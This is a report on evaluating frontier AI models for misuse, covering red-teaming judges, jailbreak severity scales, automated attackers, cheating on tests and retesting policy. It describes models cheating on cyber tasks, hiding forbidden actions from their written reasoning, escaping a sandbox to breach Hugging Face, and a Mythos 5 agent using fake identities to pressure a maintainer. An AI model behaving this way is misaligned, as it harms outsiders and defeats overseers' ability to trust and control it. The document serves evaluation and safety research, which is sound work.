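The number of attempts a researcher allows can by itself greatly change the result. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, a researcher who tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 5%, while one who allows ten tries and counts any success could report 40%.

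The choice of judge also matters. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The team then had eight automated judges grade the same answers from two older open-weight models, and one researcher graded the answers to one of the attacks by hand.

| Judge | Success rate against Llama-2 | Success rate against Llama-3 |
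|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 looks safer when graded by the HarmBench classifier and more vulnerable when graded by OpenAI's tool, but human grades show little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed many answers that complied with requests for misinformation, while OpenAI's tool, which processed only the answer, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The measured success rate also depends on the pass mark. When one judge graded answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% if only 5s did.

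The experiment used old models and relied on one person's grades, which are an imperfect standard. But it shows that a gap of a few percentage points can come entirely from the judge. Larger gaps are safer to interpret. An attack that altered the model's internal workings had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than one that only changed the prompt, depending on which of the eight judges scored them.

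### What a failed attack can prove

A failed attack is as ambiguous as a failed capability test, since the attacker may just have been unlucky or unskilled. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a failure provides.

If a model gives harmful help on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 520 independent prompts has a 59% chance of finding nothing ($0.999^{520}$). Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the model failed on one prompt in 10,000. Fixed tests are therefore much better at checking for common failures than for rare, catastrophic ones. These figures are optimistic because many test prompts are variations on the same idea. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

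When attackers adapt, each campaign should count as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires another person to start fresh, without shared notes. By this standard, the 5.7 million messages in Gray Swan's contest amount to far fewer trials.

Kaur's next point is that a good test has to succeed more often against weak safeguards than against strong ones. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign breaks weak safeguards and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks strong ones. After $n$ independent campaigns have all failed, the odds that the safeguards are weak change by this factor:

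$$\left(\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}\right)^n$$

If attack campaigns break weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, one failed campaign divides the odds that the safeguards are weak by nine. If campaigns break strong safeguards 85% of the time, a failed campaign reduces those odds by only a third, even though campaigns still break weak safeguards 90% of the time. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a test informative.

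To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model they know a competent attacker should be able to break. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks work on them. AISI's record is a rough substitute. Its experts had broken every system they tested up to late 2025, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak in Fable would be evidence of stronger safeguards, and much better evidence than the same failure by an unknown team.

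### Automated attackers that learn

Expert campaigns are expensive, and a developer may need many of them for each release. Researchers have therefore built programs that adapt as they go. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe one such program, from Microsoft Research. (This is a different team from the one behind the computer-based uplift study.) CART uses one AI model as the Challenger, which writes the tests, and another as the Judge. The model under test is the Target. Each round has five steps:

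1. CART uses the results so far to choose a type of risk and a general strategy.
2. The Challenger writes a test, often by adapting a stored case from a public benchmark.
3. The Target answers or, if it is an agent, acts using simulated tools.
4. The Judge decides whether the Target failed and how serious the failure was.
5. CART saves the result and uses it to plan the next round.

CART has to divide its budget between known weaknesses and risks it has barely tested. For each risk $r$, it draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the number of tests so far, $n_r$, and the number of failures, $f_r$:

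$$\theta_r \sim \text{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1)$$

CART then tests the risk with the highest draw. A risk with no tests yet has an average draw of 50%. One with two failures in ten tests averages 25%, and one with no failures in 50 tests averages about 2%. CART therefore explores new risks, returns often to those where it has often found failures, and seldom tests those where it has repeatedly found none.

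CART produced a higher failure rate than unchanged benchmark prompts for every model where a comparison was available. In one experiment on Kimi K2.6, the unchanged prompts produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the Judge, while CART produced rates between 8.1% and 77%, depending on the Challenger and the Judge.

That wide range is CART's main weakness as a measuring tool. The average failure rate was 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the Challenger and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of Challenger accounted for about 74% of the variation, and the choice of Judge for about 6%. A developer that upgraded its Challenger between releases could easily conclude that its new model was less safe than the old one.

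The Judge can still matter a lot in a particular pairing, because its verdicts guide the search. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, CART reported a failure rate of 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the Judge and 77% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the Judge.

Many of these failures are also unrelated to misuse. CART's 12 types of risk include false statements, excessive refusals and wrong claims about the model's own identity. On a collection of harmful-request benchmarks, susceptibility to jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates. Some of CART's advantage over the unchanged prompts therefore comes from testing for other kinds of fault.

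Because CART deliberately concentrates on weaknesses, its failure rate is not an estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using several Judges or human review before drawing broader safety conclusions. To compare two models' safeguards, testers could limit the search to misuse and give both models the same Challenger, Judge and budget. They could also keep the successful prompts as regression tests.

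### Scoring jailbreaks by their consequences

A break rate counts trivial and catastrophic breaks equally. This became a practical problem in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The US government learned that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

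Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right to measure a jailbreak by what an attacker gains beyond existing tools.

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it would draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. It proposed four criteria:

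- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the technique.

Anthropic also based its response on the score. It would begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and it planned to have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

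In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level, which they can raise if the formula understates the danger but can't lower. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0.

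The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft standard of this kind, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on four criteria very similar to those in Anthropic's draft, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware notes the strong resemblance in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* but could not confirm that one came from the other. The Forum is taking comments until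 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Both scales cover only cyber misuse, so there is still no common rating for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. Because their baseline moves, a series of small gains can each receive a low score while the total danger grows, as can also happen in uplift trials that compare each release only with the last one. Assessors could record what the model produced and which tools they compared it with, so that others can later rescore the jailbreak against an earlier baseline.

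In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, reports that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious their findings are and decide alone when to act. A common severity scale gives both sides the same criteria, but the developer can still choose the lower score unless someone independent decides it.

Scale AI's own scheme avoids the moving baseline by measuring what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only needs a target. Graders also score the request before they read the answer, so that a harmless answer doesn't make a dangerous request look innocent. The same working scanner is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim.

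## Whether a test run can be trusted

Graders usually check only what a model produces, so they can give full marks for work it did not do. In many hacking tests, a program checks whether the model has submitted a hidden piece of text, called the flag. If the model found the flag in a solution posted online, or took it from the software that runs the test, the program still records a success. The program has scored the flag correctly, but the run is not valid evidence that the model could break into the target.

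A run can also be invalid when the model fails. If testers leave out a password that the task requires, the model will fail no matter how capable it is. In misuse testing, this is the more dangerous mistake, because a developer could take the failure as evidence that the model is below a threshold.

### How often models try to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that pursues the goal through a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Scope matters because hacking tasks require the model to break into systems, and only some of the systems it can reach are targets.

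Britain's safety institute examined five models' attempts at its cyber tasks and found that all five had tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
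| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If each model had 475 runs, chance could explain the differences in cheating rate among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its model, so testers have to measure it again for each release.

Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the test software for answers. The table counts attempts, and a failed attempt does not raise a score. The institute also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and it knows of no case where undetected cheating raised a score. It can't rule out such cases, because nobody can count the ones that reviewers missed.

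To find the attempts, AISI used a second AI model as a monitor, which read the full record of each run. A monitor can miss cheating or flag an honest run. The institute revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cases that people had already found. It describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. That is right only if false alarms are rare, as a simple formula shows:

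$$r = cs + (1 - c)f$$

Here $r$ is the reported cheating rate, $c$ is the true rate, $s$ is the share of cheating runs that the monitor catches, and $f$ is the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of cheating runs. If it wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, a reported rate of 14.1% means a true rate of about 15.5%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true rate is about 12.1%, lower than the reported rate. The institute's post gives neither error rate, so readers can't make this correction. The monitor may also miss a larger share of cases than the institute estimated, because the cases people found by hand were probably easier to spot.

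Asking the model whether it cheated takes less work but is unreliable. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

A model's written reasoning is also not enough to show whether it cheated. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model sets how much it writes at each step. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action. In other cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model took it anyway. Testers therefore need a record of the model's actions that does not depend on what the model writes about them.

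### What cheating did to one headline result

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, it got hold of hidden tests or answers. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
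|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the 131-day doubling time METR had estimated for earlier models, an increase of that size would take about 20 months.

The effect is so large because the cheating occurred on several of the long tasks that determine where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if testers leave those runs out and 80% if it counts as success. The model's horizon is below the length of these tasks in the first case and above it in the other two.

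METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The rule is reasonable for ranking models, since a model should not get credit for work it hasn't done. But a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it properly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low. The test therefore did almost nothing to establish an upper bound on the model's abilities, which is needed to rule out a dangerous capability.

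METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion is probably right, but the trend is weak support for a safety verdict, because testers need to detect models that depart from it.

The terms of access also limit how far outsiders can rely on an evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information.

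The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the affected tasks again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes that task wording and scaffold prompts affect how often models cheat.

### When agents under test acted against real people

Cheating can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. OpenAI was running a hacking test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's systems held the answers to the test.

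AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different kind of incident, which took place at the UK institute between 25 and 28 July 2026. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

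In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything.

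Several factors contributed to the agents going out of scope. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had general security monitoring, but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

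The incident also affected the validity of the results. One agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them, so those runs were not independent. The usual calculations for repeated attempts rely on runs being independent. Restoring the simulated network between runs does not solve this if agents can leave things on the internet.

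AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume after three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how the institute designs tests and their environments. The pause lasted about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

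### Realism against containment

The July incident was possible because the model had internet access and the developer's safeguards were switched off. Testers use both settings to measure what a model could do for a real attacker. An attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model without internet access may do worse in a test than it would if an attacker used it. But with both settings, little except the model's own restraint protects outsiders. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

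One compromise is to allow only connections that the task needs. US agencies recommended this in voluntary guidance published on 16 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators would keep a strict list of permitted connections and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. The drawback is that testers have to predict what an attacker would want. They can reduce the problem by recording every blocked request, adding the harmless tools requested, and rerunning the test.

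Another option is to simulate the internet. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an environment with thousands of artificial websites, built for testing agents that use a web browser. When an agent requests a real web address, the system redirects the request to a local copy. Each run starts from the same state, so nothing carries over from the last one. Google did not build this for misuse tests, and an artificial web would be less useful to a model that needs obscure technical information. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replications of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

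Testers can leave the model's own safeguards off while a separate monitor blocks actions against outsiders. If the monitor stops a legitimate approach by mistake, testers should record the run as interrupted rather than failed.

Containment by cutting off the internet makes a success easier to trust, because searching online for solutions was one of the most common ways to cheat. The loss of realism may also be small for some tasks, since web browsing rarely helped gpt-oss in hacking contests. A stronger model might make better use of browsing, so testers would need to repeat that comparison.

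### Checks and the time they take

A programme that tests every new model needs to find invalid runs routinely. Some of the checks can be ready before the model arrives.

Testers should first audit the test environment by trying to reach the outside world from inside it, because written assurances of isolation can be wrong. In four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In a test that Irregular ran for OpenAI, a fictional target had the same name as a real web domain, and the model broke into the real site. Audits should therefore also check that invented names do not belong to anyone. AI models can help, and AISI has used them to look for configuration errors in its research platform. Audits still miss errors, such as the router error in Zero Energy.

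Testers should also run a known solution through each task to confirm that it can be solved. This would have exposed the task in one of AISI's earlier tests that was accidentally impossible. During that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. For tasks with no known solution, testers can at least check that the tools work and the instructions are correct.

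Testers could catch false successes by including tasks that can't be solved. For example, they could remove the flag from a simulated network and mix that task in with the ordinary ones. Any success would then have to come from cheating or a faulty grader. Testers need to remove something essential, because a network that looks secure may not be. Experts had found no complete route through Zero Energy, but two models did. If a model passes none of 20 unsolvable tasks, its true rate of false successes on such tasks could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 tasks, the limit falls to about 3%. Models may cheat more when they can't succeed honestly, so testers should run these tasks only in a sealed environment and should not use the results to estimate the cheating rate on ordinary tasks.

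Every run also needs a log of the model, task and scaffold versions, the instructions, the network rules, the safeguard settings and the budget. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a testing company should be able to tell a client, months later, whether a newly discovered fault affected its runs. Irregular traced its customers' incidents to one problem in one test scenario. Automatic logging takes almost no time during a test, but testers can't recreate a missing log afterwards. Saving transcripts is just as important. After the July incident, the UK institute scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

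Reading transcripts takes the most time, and it can't start until the model has run. At half an hour per run, one reviewer would need about 240 hours, or six weeks, to read 475 runs. If a monitor flags 67 runs and the reviewer reads only those and a random 60 of the rest, the work takes about 64 hours, or eight working days. Even if the 60 contain no cheating, there could still be about 20 undetected cases among the 408 runs that the monitor did not flag. Transcripts of long attacks would take much longer to read.

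These delays matter when a release is near. SecureBio had only a week with GPT-5.5. Repeating a faulty run can also be slow. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took nearly 43 hours. AISI warns that pressure to keep up with releases may leave outside testers too little time for the checks needed for a reliable result.

When time is short, testers should first review the runs that matter most for the decision. If the result suggests that a model is dangerous, they should check the successes for cheating, and if it suggests that the model is safe, they should check the failures for broken tasks. If some runs are still doubtful, testers can publish the result under each way of counting them, as METR did, and state how many transcripts nobody has read.

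## Deciding when to test again

Even a valid test result describes only one model, with particular tools and safeguards, at one time. Developers keep changing the models, tools and safeguards. They can't repeat every test after every change, so they need rules for deciding which changes require retesting.

### Events that make an old result unreliable

A finding that a model is dangerous stays valid longer than a finding that it is safe, because later improvements to the software around the model can add to what it can do. A model that failed to build a working attack on a hardened browser might succeed with better software, but better software won't undo an earlier success. A developer that already applies a threshold's protections can therefore skip many repeats of the tests for that threshold and spend the time on its safeguards and on the next threshold.

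| Event | What to repeat | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | capability tests, safeguard tests and expert red-teaming | the threat model |
| More training of the same model | quick capability tests, then full ones if scores rise; safeguard tests, because training can weaken refusals | human trials, if capability has barely changed |
| New tools, or a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) | long tasks and simulated attacks; safeguard tests that use the new feature | scores on short questions that don't need the feature |
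| A change in safeguards | old jailbreaks, plus new attacks by people who can adapt | capability tests run without safeguards |
| A better scaffold | tasks in which the model works as an agent | scores on questions that need no tools |
| Released weights | capability tests after further training and with refusals removed | earlier capability scores, as a minimum |
| Evidence of real misuse | safeguard tests that copy the attacker's method; a review of the threat model | capability tests, unless the attacker got more out of the model than testers did |

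These events can overlap. A developer that strengthens its safeguards by training the model to refuse more has also changed the model, so it should run a quick capability test as well. A better scaffold is the easiest event to miss, since someone other than the developer may have written it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to watching for new elicitation methods and reassessing its tests when necessary.

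Small changes can also add up over several releases. Testers can miss the total change if they compare each release only with the one before, as some uplift trials do. It is safer to compare each version with the last one that had a full test.

### What the developers' policies require

The main policies use different triggers for retesting. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

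| Developer | What triggers an assessment | What gets lighter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a report on all its public models every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | similar models, which it can analyse as a group |
| OpenAI | every frontier model it plans to release, much more capable agents, and major changes such as releasing weights or allowing fine-tuning | versions derived from a model below the High threshold, unless it expects a significant gain in capability |
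| Google | the first external release of a new frontier model | later versions without important new capabilities, and low-risk releases to a few trusted testers |

All three companies decide for themselves what counts as a "significant" or "material" change. Google gives the most detail on how it decides. After each round of post-training (training done after a model's initial training), Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. This prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed.

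Google bases this comparison on factors such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, which might not reveal a gain limited to hacking. Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that security material in training can raise a model's hacking score by itself. Google may also run quick versions of its misuse tests at this stage. It should always do so, since automated tests cost little.

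Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval encouraged rushed work. One round had finished three days late, and Anthropic said the delay had given its teams time to improve elicitation. It also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

A six-month schedule is too slow by itself, since Anthropic published results for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. The separate analysis for significantly more capable models partly fills this gap. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, so the longer report supplements testing at release.

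A developer can base the interval on how fast its models are improving:

$$T = \frac{L - s}{g}$$

Here $T$ is the time in months before the next full test, $L$ is the score that would cause concern, $s$ is the current score, and $g$ is the expected monthly gain in points. If $L$ is 75, $s$ is 63 and $g$ is 2, the next test is due within six months. If $g$ doubles to 4, the test is due within three months.

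Google similarly sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. But a formula based on steady progress gives little protection against a sudden jump, such as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy to Astra's success.

### What governments require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 is a transparency law for frontier AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both.

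For models that the EU rules cover, OpenAI updates its safety report if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training might have changed the model's capabilities, a new use might have increased the risk, or a serious incident might have occurred. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if any of these conditions applies:

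- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

The one-month exemption avoids duplicate work, because the report on the new model should cover a greater capability. But if the new model's release is delayed, the old report stays out of date for longer. Good safeguards on the new model also don't make the old one safe, because people may still be able to use the old one.

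The "similarly safe or safer" exemption depends on a reliable comparison with an earlier model, which is harder to make when capability and safeguards change together. Astra refuses more known jailbreaks than Sol but can do much more damage if one works. A fair comparison would have to account for both the chance of a jailbreak and its consequences.

Under SB 53, OpenAI documents its assessments in a transparency report. The company defines the risks it must assess to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and have not prescribed technical measures. Developers therefore still choose most of their own tests, and requiring them to report the results doesn't ensure that the tests are good.

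The US government has been taking a more direct role in testing. Axios reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Meanwhile, developers were objecting to the government's largely ad hoc testing. Classifying the process helps keep test questions out of training data, but it could stop outsiders from learning which changes trigger a test or what counts as a worrying score.

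### How long outside testers get and what they can publish

Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days. It requires such a review if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review, which may be private. The trust and the board may receive the report before the review is finished, but Anthropic wants to move towards completing reviews beforehand.

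Having 30 days to review a report is different from having 30 days to test a model, because a reviewer can find weak reasoning in a document but may need access to the model to find a capability that the developer missed. OpenAI arranges outside capability tests when it thinks a release needs deeper examination and suitable testers are available. Testers may have little time, as when SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5.

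A week is especially short for simulated attacks. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours per success on Zero Energy, 12 runs done one after another would take about 21 days. Testers can run them in parallel if they have enough computers and the developer allows enough traffic, but they still need time to prepare the test, read the transcripts and repeat faulty runs. Developers could give testers an early version of the model to prepare with, leaving the final days for checking what has changed.

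For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability results, its reasons for releasing the model and, if the model is above the High threshold, information on safeguards. It may summarise or remove sensitive details. Anthropic also removes some details from its public risk reports, but it discloses this and shares an unredacted version with at least 200 employees. These employees can raise concerns, but they do not replace outsiders with access to the model.

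### Precaution when tests can't settle the question

Developers can also act before testing is complete. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the benefit of acting before a capability level is confirmed. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, it immediately tightened security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. If it had waited until it confirmed the level on 1 September, it would have spent another 25 days working on a Critical model with weaker controls.

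The precaution contributed to major delays and extra computing, as did OpenAI's response to the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

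Restricting a model as a precaution can also hinder people with good reasons to use it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses before attackers could use them.

A simple rule can help developers weigh these costs:

$$pH > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model has reached the threshold, $H$ is the harm the protections would prevent if the model has reached it, and $C$ is the cost of the protections. If $H$ is 100 and $C$ is 5, in the same units, the protections are worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 5%. The true values are very uncertain, but when the possible harm is catastrophic, even a small chance of it can justify an expensive precaution.

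Treating a model as over the threshold only works if the developer knows what protections to apply. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra in August, because some training and testing already met its new security requirements. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It is hard to judge whether this met the framework's standard, because the 2025 text left the Critical safeguards to be worked out later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

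Once a model reaches the highest threshold, further capability gains can't trigger a higher one. GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy more quickly and cheaply than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's framework had no level above Critical. From that point, the company has to ask at each release whether its safeguards are still strong enough for what the model can do.

OpenAI has begun to ask this question earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That is a sensible change now that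 models can cause harm during testing, before anyone outside the company can use them.

### Why open-weight releases need a forecast

A developer can't recall or restrict copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. It therefore has to forecast what people will be able to do with the model for as long as they keep using it, including with better scaffolds, further training and cheaper computing.

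Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A precautionary label doesn't help much, because users can remove or avoid most of the safeguards developers normally add. The most reliable precaution is to delay releasing a model's weights or withhold them, but Zhang notes that governments have no clear process for deciding when to do this.

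Supporters of open weights reply that broad access helps more people find and fix weaknesses. Open-weight models also let organisations keep their data private and give researchers access that closed models don't. Zhang doubts that the benefits to defenders will always outweigh the benefits to attackers, because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to protect against all of them. A forecast should therefore consider both what attackers could do with the model and how quickly defenders could use it.

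How long open-weight models take to match closed ones is one guide to when to test again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks such as The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
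| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The institute estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate for simulated networks is less reliable because the institute has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

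Low cost can make an open-weight model dangerous even if it is less capable. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, someone could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek. Repetition could help a great deal with steps that DeepSeek sometimes completes, though not with steps it can never complete. The institute also found that repeating a request a few times was enough to get past DeepSeek's occasional refusals.

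Defenders can use the lag to estimate a rough deadline. Mythos Preview made its large advance in April 2026. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would have matched it between August and November. AISI warns against relying on such a projection, because the earlier pattern doesn't show whether open-weight developers can reproduce a sudden jump.

In July 2026, the UK institute and its American counterpart published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised to release at the end of the month. They found that the model trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability, but TechInformed reported that it completed a simulated network attack. A model can be dangerous even if it trails the leaders, so developers should compare it with a fixed level of harm as well as with its rivals.

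A forecast also has to account for users fine-tuning the model. The UK institute found in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Testing only the released version would miss this weakness.

### Whether real misuse changes the tests

Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in cyberattacks. Testers can learn from such cases which methods real attackers prefer and how these differ from the ones testers imagined.

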